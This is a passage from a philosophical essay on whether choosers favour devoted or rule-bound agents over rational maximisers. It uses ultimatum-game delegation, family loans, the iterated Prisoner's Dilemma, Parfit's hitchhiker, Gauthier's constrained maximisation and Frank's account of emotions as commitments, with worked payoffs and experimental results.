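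One sign of that would be inconsistency. Suppose Nadia would rather stay for her boss than go to choir, would rather go to choir than earn £60 babysitting, and would rather babysit than stay for her boss. Her preferences run in a circle, so no utility function fits them. The circle shows that something is wrong but not which preference is mistaken, and it might be her liking for choir. Inconsistencies are also easy to explain away. If she stays when her boss asks in person and goes home when he emails, she can say that refusing someone to his face is a different outcome from ignoring a message. This test would also miss a complete pushover, because someone who always gives in is consistent.

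Regret is better evidence in some cases. If Nadia wishes she had gone to choir because the client cancelled and her work was wasted, she has only had bad luck. If she regrets staying every time, without having learned anything new, it looks more like a bias. Still, people often feel sorry about what they gave up while believing they were right to do so. It would be clearer evidence if she would pay £10 on Monday for an excuse that made it impossible to stay on Thursday, because that would mean she regards her own staying as a failure.

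The remaining test is whether Nadia would still endorse her devotion after reflecting on it. Sen proposed that people have preferences over outcomes and also rank preference rankings themselves. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), a blog post on the essay, gives the example of someone who wishes he liked vegetarian food more, and who may therefore order the vegetarian dish even though he would rather eat lamb. Suppose Nadia finds out that her boss asks only her because everyone else refuses, and that each evening she stays saves him £15. Her staying probably came from a bias if she then wishes she minded his disapproval less, and probably from a value if she still wants to be someone who helps.

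This test probably comes closest to what Goetz means by bias, but Nadia has to reflect with the character she already has. If her upbringing made her devoted enough, she will approve of her devotion. The agents that Goetz imagines powerful people manufacturing could likewise be consistent, feel no regret and endorse their own servitude, and so pass all three tests. There may be a lot wrong with making such agents, but they wouldn't be irrational. The origin of a concern doesn't settle whether it is irrational either, since evolution gave people their appetite for food as well as much of their altruism.

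Choosers have some reason to prefer agents who act on values to agents who act on biases. Goetz wrote that someone who does your will because it makes them happy, or because of an irrational bias, is more reliable than someone who does it only as long as his calculations tell him to. But the fact that something makes you happy is an ordinary reason to do it. If Nadia regrets her evenings at the office, she may find a way to stop, but if she is glad of them, she will probably carry on. A boss who could inspect her would therefore want to know how she feels about them.

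### When devotion costs the chooser

In the cases so far, more devotion from the agent has never left the chooser worse off. Goetz thought this was true in general. The third premise of his argument is that "adding a bias towards person A's utility is always better for person A", but this fails when other people respond to the agent's character.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it as proposed, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is £10, offers have to be in whole pounds, and the responder, Priya, sends a delegate to answer for her. If the delegate cares only about Priya's money, he will accept £1, because it is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this will offer £1. A proposer who knows that the delegate will refuse anything below £5 will offer £5. Priya should therefore send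 a delegate who would refuse £4, even though refusing it would leave her with nothing.

That delegate can be rational too. Suppose he gives a weight of w to each pound Priya receives and −3 to each pound by which the proposer's share exceeds hers. He accepts an offer of £x if wx is greater than 3(10 − 2x). A selfish proposer who knows this will make the lowest offer the delegate accepts.

| Delegate's weight on Priya's money (w) | Lowest offer he accepts, which is what Priya gets |
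|---|---|
| 1 | £5 |
| 2 | £4 |
| 5 | £3 |
| 10 | £2 |
| 25 | £1 |

The five delegates' decision procedures differ only in the value of w, so this is the comparison Goetz asked for. Each increase in devotion costs Priya a pound.

Goetz could reply that Priya still wants a delegate whose character serves her interests, and that this is all he means by a bias towards her. But then the premise is only that choosers prefer agents who are good for them. It no longer follows that they will choose agents who care about them, or that the agents they choose will turn into their subroutines. The delegate who gets Priya £5 is the least devoted to her of the five, and he cares more about fairness than about her money.

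The economist Thomas Schelling had made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to make concessions. One way to do that is to send an agent who can't change his instructions or who has incentives of his own. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than a private motorist can, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases.

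Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, studied games in which players send delegates and everyone knows the delegates' contracts. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. They show that every Pareto optimal outcome of the original game can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the game between delegates. (A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that doesn't rely on threats or promises a player would be unwilling to carry out.) Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is Pareto optimal, so players who can't cooperate directly may be able to do so through delegates. But a split of £9 and £1 is also Pareto optimal, so the result doesn't imply that delegation will be fair.

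The other side has to know about the contract. If the proposer couldn't see the instructions, Priya would do best to tell her delegate to accept anything, and a proposer who expected this would offer £1. Two tough delegates can also leave both sides with nothing, as when the proposer's delegate won't offer more than £4 and Priya's won't take less than £5.

There is some experimental evidence that people can lose money by looking soft. In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran an ultimatum game in which players could act through delegates. When the responder used a delegate whom the proposer couldn't observe, her share fell, because proposers thought the delegate would be readier to accept tough offers. Proposers who used delegates got more, even though the delegates couldn't commit them to anything. The experiment shows that responders can lose money because of what others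 believe about their representatives, but it supports only part of the counterexample, because it didn't vary how much delegates cared about the people they represented.

Altruism can have the same effect without any delegates. In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) criticise the view that altruism makes groups more productive or helps families share resources better. They argue that altruists are often easy to exploit and may be very reluctant to punish people who betray them, which makes agreements hard to enforce. To discourage exploitation, an altruist may do something undesirable in advance, which can leave everyone worse off.

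A loan within a family shows how this can happen. A mother can lend her selfish daughter money to open a shop. If she doesn't, each of them gets 2. If she lends and the daughter repays, each gets 3. If the daughter keeps the money, the mother can let it go or take her to court. If she lets it go, she gets 0 and the daughter gets 5. If she goes to court, she gets 1 and the daughter gets 0.

If her daughter didn't repay a loan, a selfish mother would sue, because she gets 1 by suing and 0 by letting the money go. The daughter knows this and repays, so the mother lends and both get 3. Suppose instead that the mother values each unit her daughter receives at half a unit of her own. Suing is then worth 1 to her and letting the money go is worth 2.5, so she wouldn't sue, and the daughter would keep the money. Knowing this, the mother refuses the loan, which is worth 3 to her (her own 2 plus half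 of her daughter's 2). Both get 2, but they would each have got 3 if the mother had been selfish.

The result changes again if the mother cares more. With a weight above 0.2 she won't go to court, but with a weight above two-thirds she will lend even though she knows her daughter will keep the money. The daughter then gets 5. Goetz had asked why a boss would settle for "unselfish" when he could get "self-sacrificing". The daughter would also prefer a self-sacrificing lender, but her second choice would be a selfish one rather than one who was moderately unselfish.

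The moderately kind mother could also solve the problem by lending through a bank, on terms that required the bank to collect and that she couldn't change later. The daughter would repay, and both would get 3. The mother would care about her daughter as much as before, but she would no longer decide whether to sue.

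## Whether a rational agent can reciprocate, keep promises and carry out threats

The mother needs a bank only because she is making a single loan. If she and her daughter expected to keep dealing with each other, she could refuse to lend again after a default, and even a selfish daughter might repay so she could borrow again. Any rational agent can return good treatment in the hope of receiving more.

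### Repeated encounters

Consider the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that after every round there is a probability c that the players will meet for another. One player follows a strategy that game theorists call GRIM. She cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. The other player cares only about his own points. If he always cooperates, he gets 3 in every round and can expect a total of

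3 + 3c + 3c² + … = 3/(1 − c).

If he defects at once, he gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + c/(1 − c). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − c) ≥ 5 + c/(1 − c).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − c gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4c, so c must be at least 0.5. This is a weak condition, since a game with c = 0.5 lasts only two rounds on average. If c is 0.8, he can expect 15 from cooperating and 9 from defecting.

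Her threat to stop cooperating is believable because punishing him this way is also best for her. Once he has defected, she expects him to defect again, and her best reply is to defect too.

Forgiveness makes cooperation harder to sustain. A player who follows Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Her partner can defect once, gaining 2, and then cooperate through one round of punishment, in which he gets 0 instead of 3. He gains nothing overall if 3c is at least 2, so c now has to be at least two-thirds.

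If the players know which round will be the last, they will defect in that round, because nothing follows it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and by the same reasoning they will defect in every round back to the first. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. This can be rational, because a player who thinks her partner might be playing Tit for Tat may do best to cooperate until near the end. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, though, since two players who always defect are also in equilibrium.

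An employer who can offer a long relationship therefore has less need to inspect workers' character, and mainly has to worry about how a selfish worker will behave in the last month.

### The hitchhiker

David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Both would gain from helping each other with the harvest, but they have no affection for each other. The farmer whose corn ripens second would have to help first, and he expects no help in return once his neighbour's harvest is in. So he doesn't help, and both lose their crops for lack of trust.

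Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man whose car breaks down in the desert. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying, so he knows that he would break his promise. He also can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The driver therefore sees that he wouldn't pay, and leaves him there.

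Suppose the ride is worth £1,000 to him, the reward is £100, and the detour would cost the driver £50. He would gain £900 if he were the kind of person who pays. He gets nothing, because at home he would compare £1,000 with £900 and keep the money.

Parfit argues that the stranded man can't solve the problem by deciding in the desert to pay, because he can't decide to do what he knows he won't do. If he always picks the best act available, he won't pay once he reaches his front door, since paying then can't affect the ride he has already had. A decision made in the desert helps only if it still binds him at home, and past decisions don't bind him.

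This case supports Goetz better than the hiring examples do. The hitchhiker loses in every sense: the driver doesn't take him, he ends up with less money, and he gets less of what he wants than he would have with a more trustworthy character. He is left behind because he both gives too little weight to rewarding the driver and decides afresh at every step. An altruist who would rather send the £100 to famine relief than give it to a driver would be left behind too, so selfishness isn't the explanation.

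A trustworthy traveller can do better than a cheat even if the driver judges people only slightly better than chance. Suppose half the people who ask for lifts would pay, and she can tell which kind she has met with accuracy a. With these numbers, if a is above one half, she does best to take those who look trustworthy and leave the rest. A trustworthy traveller can then expect 900a, and one who would cheat can expect 1,000(1 − a). The trustworthy traveller does better if a is greater than 10/19, or about 53%. The threshold is this low because the reward is small compared with the value of the ride.

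A change in the hitchhiker's values would also save him. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong post, argues that situations like this one select for minds that pay even when paying brings no future benefit. A commenter replied that standard decision theory can explain the same behaviour. Natural selection could have made people bad at lying and averse to breaking promises. If breaking his word would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing £150, he maximises his utility by paying the £100. The driver sees this and takes him home.

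The post argues that a special concern for the rescuer is an extra assumption, because a selfish person with the right decision procedure would act the same way. But the two explanations sometimes make different predictions. In the post's version, a perfect predictor rescues the traveller only if he will later hand over one cent, and nobody asks him for a promise. A man whose only unusual value is a dislike of breaking his word would keep the cent, so the predictor would leave him to die. Gratitude might save him, and so might a decision procedure under which he pays whenever being known to pay would have been better. Functional decision theory, a rival to the standard theory, is one attempt to describe such a procedure.

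### Revenge

Revenge was Goetz's first example of useful irrationality. One commenter on *Rationalists lose when others choose* imagined that Russia has destroyed New York and promised to stop there if the US president doesn't retaliate. Retaliating would only make things worse for both countries, so a president who looks only at the consequences of his present options will do nothing. But the Russians could attack safely if they knew beforehand that he reasoned this way, and they might not have attacked if they had known he would take revenge.

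Suppose a victim loses 10 when she is attacked and a further 4 if she retaliates. If she never retaliates and the attacker can tell, she loses 10. If she always retaliates, she loses nothing when this deters the attacker and 14 when it doesn't, so she does better on average if her character prevents more than two attacks in seven. She has to retaliate only when an attacker misreads her or doesn't care, whereas the trustworthy hitchhiker has to pay every time someone rescues him.

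Goetz's commenter thought it could be rational to follow a strategy that does better overall, even if some of its acts don't maximise utility on their own. Goetz called this irrelevant because he thought calculating agents were less reliable anyway. The commenter answered that if an agent openly displays its calculations, others can work out its future decisions. Goetz replied that it is easier to predict a response to a stimulus than the result of a calculation. He may be right about people. Anger comes faster than reasoning about strategy and is harder to stop, which is why some theorists regard emotions as commitments. But a simple rule is as easy to predict as anger, and a calculating agent could have good reason to adopt one.

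Being able to carry out threats isn't always attractive, either. Parfit calls a statement a threat if carrying it out would be worse for both the speaker and the listener, and a warning if it would be worse only for the listener. Suppose everyone can read everyone else, and nobody does what would be worse for themselves. Someone who then became a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats, could demand the largest share of every joint project. He could even enslave the others by threatening to destroy them and himself.

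A person can defend herself against a threat-fulfiller by becoming a "threat-ignorer", who refuses to give in even when refusing will be worse for her. A threat-fulfiller who can see this has no reason to threaten her. Parfit thinks that in a transparent world it would probably be best for each person to become trustworthy and ignore threats. People seek out partners who keep promises, whereas a threat-fulfiller profits mostly from people who can't refuse to deal with him.

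### Rational irrationality

According to the theory that a person should do what is best for himself, the hitchhiker should become trustworthy if that would make him better off. Parfit calls this the Self-interest Theory, and it gives each person the aim that his life go as well as possible for him. Expected utility theory is broader but has the same problem. Under either theory, an agent who can acquire a beneficial disposition should do so, even though some of the acts it produces are mistakes by the theory's own standard.

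Parfit doesn't think this refutes the Self-interest Theory. Under the theory, the hitchhiker should make his life go well, but he need not be someone who always does what is best for himself. If he could become trustworthy and doesn't, the bad result comes from failing to follow the theory.

Parfit also argues that, on any plausible theory of rationality, it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In his example, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The robber will probably kill them all anyway, to stop them identifying him. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and tells the robber that he loves his children and would like him to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", since it was rational to take the drug even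 though what the man does under its influence is crazy.

Parfit's second example concerns two people on a desert island. One has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, so he can force the other to work as his slave. The slave manages to become a threat-ignorer, which should free him. He may have had to persuade himself that it is always rational to ignore threats, and this too was worth doing. But the bomber briefly forgets that the slave has changed and threatens to blow them both up unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave refuses, knowing what will happen, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to acquire the disposition and the belief, but still irrational to withhold the coconut.

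On this view the trustworthy hitchhiker acts irrationally when he pays, though he was right to become someone who would. Goetz could therefore say that the driver has selected for irrationality. But the hitchhiker is £900 better off as a result, so it would be odd to call his irrationality a handicap.

### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued against Parfit that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He defended a disposition called constrained maximisation. A straightforward maximiser always picks the act that is best for him given what others do. A constrained maximiser keeps to mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep to them, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser.

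One argument seems to show that a constrained maximiser must do worse than a straightforward one. If the other player is going to cooperate, the straightforward maximiser exploits him, while the constrained maximiser gets the smaller reward of cooperation. If the other player is going to defect, they do equally well. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) describes how Gauthier compares an argument for straightforward maximisation among transparent agents with an argument for constraint, and endorses the argument for constraint. The case for constraint is that if people can see how others are disposed to act, and cooperate only with those they expect to cooperate, a straightforward maximiser will meet fewer cooperators.

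Gauthier then allowed for people who are only translucent. He set the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and the exploited person's payoff at 0. Each player gets u″ if they cooperate and u′ if they don't, with u″ greater than u′. Three further numbers describe the population:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward maximiser, who does recognise her and exploits her.
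- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

Everyone gets u′ unless something better or worse happens. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r, and if they recognise each other she gains u″ − u′. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r, and if he exploits her she loses u′. Her expected utility is therefore

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser gains only when he meets a constrained maximiser and exploits her, so he can expect

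u′ + rq(1 − u′).

The first is greater than the second if

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The ratio p/q compares how often constrained maximisers find each other with how often exploiters take advantage of them. The first term on the right compares what exploiters gain with the value of cooperation. The second term accounts for constrained maximisers' losses to exploiters, which matter more when constrained maximisers are rare.

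Suppose u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximisers. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so p has to be more than three times q. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 60% of the time (p) and are exploited in 10% of their encounters with exploiters (q), their expected payoff is about 0.42 and the exploiters' is about 0.37. If q rises to 30%, the payoffs become about 0.38 and 0.43, so it is a mistake to be a constrained maximiser.

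| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, divided by 5 to fit Gauthier's scale, the required ratio is 2.5 when r = 1/2. Constraint can therefore be advantageous even when people read one another imperfectly, provided they don't read one another badly.

*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, which can happen when one constrained maximiser trusts another who fails to recognise her. Such accidents don't necessarily weaken the case for constraint. One of the pair gets 0 and the other gets 1, an average of 1/2, which is more than the u′ = 1/3 each would have got if neither had cooperated.

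Franssen's main objection is that the argument may apply only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. The formula treats r as fixed, but if the other people are also choosing their dispositions, r depends on their choices. Suppose p is five times q. Constraint then pays if more than a quarter of the population are constrained. If everyone expects most others to be constrained, each has a reason to be constrained too. But if everyone expects nearly all the others to be straightforward, nobody has a reason to become constrained, and the expectation proves correct. They face the same problem as the two hunters, who can both hunt the stag or both settle for hares.

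### The objection from equilibrium

The game theorist Ken Binmore and others object to using the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of how rational agents might come to cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that the problem has no solution because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a true Prisoner's Dilemma. They conclude that if Gauthier seems to find a solution, he must have changed the game. He assumes that people can settle on a disposition before they meet and that others can see it.

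If dispositions are perfectly transparent, two constrained maximisers get 3 each. Players in every other pairing get 1 each, because a constrained maximiser defects on seeing that the other player is a straightforward maximiser. Nobody can then gain by being straightforward, so mutual constraint is an equilibrium. However, the players in this game choose dispositions rather than acts, so it is not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

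Gauthier could accept this and say that life is often more like the first game. The question then is whether people can fix their characters in advance and show them to others, which is partly an empirical matter. Someone can't settle it by saying he is a constrained maximiser, since a straightforward maximiser would say the same if he could do so convincingly.

### From the disposition to the act

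Gauthier needed to show that keeping the agreement is rational when the time comes, not just that it was rational to become someone who keeps agreements. As Darwall (2022) explains, Gauthier claimed that constrained maximisation is the theory of rational conduct that agents should accept, and therefore the correct theory. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejects this inference because it might benefit people to believe something false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, the belief would be worth acquiring, but it would still be false.

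Gauthier's other argument, drawn from nuclear deterrence, was that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate when deterrence fails, since nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. The philosopher David Lewis agreed that the intention could be rational, but denied that the retaliation would be. Parfit sides with Lewis. He argues that the policy works because of the intention, and that the acts that follow from it are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". Someone can accept the policy without endorsing those acts, just as a patient can accept a medicine without thinking that its side-effects do him any good.

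The robbery case is the hardest for Gauthier. He replied that the drugged man's crazy acts help him, because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the acts convince nobody of anything. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Under Gauthier's principle, this is rational because it results from a disposition that benefits the man, but few people would agree.

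Promises seem different, because the hitchhiker who pays is knowingly keeping an agreement from which he has gained £900. But this intuition may come from a belief that people ought to keep their promises. Gauthier wanted to derive such beliefs from rationality, so he couldn't assume them.

The dispute affects what people call rational more than whom they choose. Parfit and Gauthier would both advise the hitchhiker to become trustworthy if he can, and a driver who could read him would make the same decision whichever of them was right. Gauthier thinks a fully rational hitchhiker gets home and pays, while Parfit thinks the hitchhiker can get home only by being disposed to act irrationally. A chooser who rewards that disposition selects against people who maximise with every act, but not against people who take the best available steps to improve their lives.

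### Whether the disposition lasts

The driver also needs the hitchhiker to be trustworthy when he gets home. The philosopher Holly Smith questioned whether the disposition Gauthier described would last until the time came to act.

Parfit shows how hard it is for Gauthier to answer. Gauthier first held that acting on a disposition is rational if the agent reasonably expected, when he acquired it, that it would improve his life. This implies that the slave should die rather than give up the coconut, which Gauthier once accepted. He later required the agent to have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition did improve his life. When the fatal threat comes, the slave can see that his disposition has failed, so he may give up the coconut.

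Parfit then changes the story so that the disposition had once saved the slave's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition still improved the slave's life on the whole, so even on the revised view he should refuse the coconut and die minutes before his rescue. Gauthier could avoid this by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is good for the agent. But then he could no longer say that it is rational for the hitchhiker to pay. Trustworthiness was good for the hitchhiker in the desert, but once he is home its only effect is to cost him £100. If he could give it up when he got home and regain it the next day, he should.

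Gauthier might answer that a trustworthy person can't drop the disposition so easily. Parfit replies that this wouldn't make acting on it rational. If the slave can't bring himself to hand over the coconut, he has an excuse, but he still has no good reason to die.

The answer does help the driver. She only needs the man to pay, whether or not paying is rational. She should worry if he can change his character whenever he likes, because she can then infer little from his trustworthiness in the desert about what he will do at home. Such a man would do better if he could give up some of this ability to change before he needed a lift.

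### Reciprocators who exploit

A different objection is that another form of reciprocity may do better than constrained maximisation. The philosopher Peter Danielson modelled agents as computer programs, some of which can read one another, and asked which programs would do well against a variety of others. He built one that approximates constrained maximisation. It cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors. He built another that approximates a strategy he called reciprocal cooperation, which cooperates only with players who would cooperate if it did and defect if it didn't. It therefore defects against unconditional cooperators, since they would cooperate whatever it did.

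The following table gives each row player's points with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The last column is the average if the player is equally likely to meet each of the four kinds.

| | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximiser** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
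| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator gets 2 more than the constrained maximiser against the unconditional cooperator and the same against every other opponent. If the best disposition is the one with the highest payoff, Gauthier's argument implies that it is rational to exploit people who would never retaliate, which is a serious problem for someone who wants to derive morality from rationality.

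Constrained maximisers could refuse to cooperate with anyone who exploits the unconditional cooperators, including the reciprocal cooperators. Each encounter between a constrained maximiser and a reciprocal cooperator would then give both sides 1 instead of 3, and the averages would fall to 2 for the constrained maximisers and 2.5 for the reciprocal cooperators. The reciprocal cooperators would still be ahead, and the constrained maximisers would have lowered their own payoff to protect others. They may accept that loss if they care about the unconditional cooperators, but then they are acting from goodwill as well as reciprocity.

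Danielson's programs also differ in how attractive they are to a chooser who can read them. An unconditional cooperator should avoid the reciprocal cooperator, since she would score 0 with it, and choose the constrained maximiser, with which she would score 3. A chooser who cares only about her own points would instead choose the unconditional cooperator and exploit it, much as the chooser did in the optional Prisoner's Dilemma.

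## Emotions as visible commitments, and whom people trust

Parfit's hitchhiker blushes when he lies, so the driver can tell that he won't pay. If he had been honest, his tendency to blush would have got him home, because the driver would have seen him promise the money without blushing. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that a blush may cause great embarrassment when it reveals a lie, but that being known as a blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust.

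The economist Robert Frank developed the idea in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises the book's main proposal that emotions act as commitment devices. Guilt can stop someone from cheating even when they expect to gain by it. Anger can make someone punish a cheat even when they will lose more than they gain by doing so. Loyalty could similarly keep someone with a business partner after a better offer arrives.

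The economist Jack Hirshleifer published a similar theory in his 1987 paper *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. As the title suggests, emotions can make people carry out threats and promises they would otherwise have no reason to carry out.

*道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野, 2021), a Japanese review of Frank's article, retells a story from Schelling that Frank uses to illustrate the problem. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim. The victim promises not to go to the police, but his promise is no more believable than the hitchhiker's, so the kidnapper reluctantly kills him. Schelling suggested that the victim could give the kidnapper material for blackmail by confessing to a crime or committing one in front of him. Frank argues that a conscience would also save the victim, provided the kidnapper could see that the victim had one.

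Frank keeps the assumption that people maximise utility. He asks which tastes would help a person do well materially, and answers that a dislike of cheating may be one of them. His honest people are therefore expected-utility maximisers who care about more than their material payoff.

### Why some defectors survive

The model in Frank's book has two kinds of people, cooperators and defectors, who pair up for a single joint project. Two cooperators earn 4 each, and two defectors earn 2 each. If a cooperator works with a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 6. The payoffs are material, and the type that earns more becomes more common.

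Let h be the share of cooperators. If the two types look alike, people pair up at random. A cooperator's expected payoff is then 4h, and a defector's is 6h + 2(1 − h) = 2 + 4h. Defectors are always 2 ahead, so cooperators die out. If everyone can tell the types apart without effort, cooperators work only with each other and earn 4. Defectors are left to work with each other and earn 2, so they die out.

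Frank's main case lies between these two. A cooperator can find out what a potential partner is like, but checking lowers her payoff by 1. If she checks, she finds another cooperator and earns 4 − 1 = 3. If she doesn't, she can expect 4h, where h is the share of cooperators in the population. She is indifferent when 4h = 3, or when 75% of the population are cooperators.

| Share of cooperators | Do cooperators check? | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
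|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | yes | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | yes | 3 | 2 |
| 70% | yes | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | no | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 95% | no | 3.8 | 5.8 |

When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they check for defectors and earn more than defectors do, so the share of cooperators grows. Above 75%, checking is no longer worth the effort. Cooperators stop doing it, the remaining defectors can exploit them, and the share of cooperators falls. It therefore settles at 75%, and some defectors survive.

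At exactly 75%, the two types earn different amounts at any given moment. A defector gets 2 if cooperators are checking and 5 if they aren't. The population has to hover around 75%, with cooperators checking part of the time. If each type grows in proportion to its lead in earnings, cooperators will check about two-thirds of the time, and defectors will average 3, the same as cooperators. Cooperators therefore end up no richer than defectors, even though everyone would rather have a cooperator as a partner.

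If checking costs C, cooperators stop checking when their share of the population reaches 1 − C/4, so halving the cost from 1 to 0.5 raises that share from 75% to 87.5%. If checking costs more than 2, a cooperator who checks earns less than a defector who works with another defector, and cooperators disappear.

### When honest people look dishonest

In the book's example, anyone who pays for a check learns the truth, but in the article people have to rely on imperfect signs. 鵜野 works through a version in which each person gives off a signal of trustworthiness. The signal averages 3 among honest people and 2 among dishonest ones, but it varies a good deal within each group. Two people can enter a full joint venture, which requires trust, or a limited one, which doesn't. The full venture pays 3 each to two honest partners and 2 each to two dishonest ones. If one partner is honest and the other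 isn't, the dishonest one gets 4 and the honest one gets 1. The limited venture always pays each partner 2.

If P is the probability that a potential partner is honest, an honest person should choose the full venture when 3P + 1(1 − P) is at least 2, so P has to be at least one half. By Bayes' rule,

P = h·f_H / [h·f_H + (1 − h)·f_D],

where f_H and f_D measure how common the partner's signal is among honest and dishonest people. P therefore depends on how many honest people there are as well as on how the partner looks.

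Signals average 3 among honest people and 2 among dishonest people. If 30% of the population are honest, someone with a signal of 3 has a 44% chance of being honest, and honest people will turn him down. If 70% are honest, his chance is 81%, and others will trust even someone with a signal of 2, who has a 56% chance of being honest.

鵜野 assumes that people end up with partners whose signals are similar to their own, because everyone wants the most trustworthy-looking partner available. When it costs 0.25 to observe signals, the share of honest people settles between about 48% and 63%. Dishonest people who happen to look honest do very well, since they get into full ventures and cheat. Honest people who look untrustworthy get only 2, because of their appearance rather than their aims or reasoning.

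Honesty also gets started easily in the model. Even if nearly everyone is dishonest, about 14% of honest people have signals too high for any dishonest person to match, and these people can safely work together. Without such signals, the first honest people might find nobody willing to trust them. Suppose the most trustworthy appearance anyone can have is twenty times as common among honest people as among dishonest ones. If only one person in fifty is honest, someone with that appearance has only a 29% chance of being honest, so nobody will trust him. Honest people would have to make up nearly 5% of the population before even someone who looked that trustworthy was worth trusting.

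### Whether people can recognise a defector

Frank tested part of his theory with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993) describes their experiment, a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for real money. Students talked in groups of three, then went to separate rooms and chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two. Two cooperators got $2 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got $3 while the cooperator got nothing. The researchers added a random amount to each student's total so that nobody could work out how the others had treated them, which meant that students could not expect to gain a reputation by cooperating.

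Some groups could promise to cooperate, although nobody could enforce the promises. Other groups could not make promises and had either up to 30 minutes or no more than 10 minutes to talk. Among students who treated both partners alike, defection was about 33 percentage points less likely in the groups that could make promises than in the 10-minute groups, after controlling for sex, year of study and whether they studied economics. Defection was about 9 points less likely in the 30-minute groups without promises than in the 10-minute groups, a difference that could have been due to chance.

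The economics students defected in 60.4% of their choices and the others in 38.8%, which might give a chooser reason to avoid people trained to think about self-interest. But where students could make promises, the rates were 28.6% and 25.9%, so a chooser who asked for a promise would have learned very little from an applicant's degree.

In a companion paper, *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), the three researchers reported how well students could predict each other's choices after half an hour of conversation in which they could make promises. The students cooperated in 73.7% of their choices. Predictions of cooperation were right 80.7% of the time, and predictions of defection 56.8% of the time. About 76% of all predictions were correct, which is well above chance but only slightly better than the 74% or so that a student would have got right by expecting everyone to cooperate.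 The students recognised only about 40% of the defectors and wrongly expected about 11% of the cooperators to defect.

If Parfit's driver had this level of skill and left behind everyone she suspected, a trustworthy traveller could expect about £800 and a cheat about £600. The same skill would not protect cooperators in the students' game. Suppose that cooperators could refuse to play with anyone they suspected, in which case both sides would get $1, and that defectors played with anyone willing. A cooperator would then average about $1.43 and a defector about $1.88. Cooperators would have to recognise about two-thirds of the defectors to do better than them. The results differ because a cheat gains only slightly more from the ride than an honest traveller does, while a defector gets 50% more than a cooperator does from a partner who trusts him.

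Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, raise a similar objection based on earnings in experiments. Biologists call a visible feature that identifies altruists a "green beard". If cooperators have one, they can avoid defectors and flourish. Fehr and Fischbacher agree that people predict choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma better than chance, but they find that selfish players still earn more than conditional cooperators. They conclude that evolution would favour the selfish players.

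They also argue that choices are predictable because many people cooperate conditionally. If two people have just promised to cooperate and each believes the other, both may cooperate, and each will have predicted the other's choice correctly without needing to detect a fixed trait.

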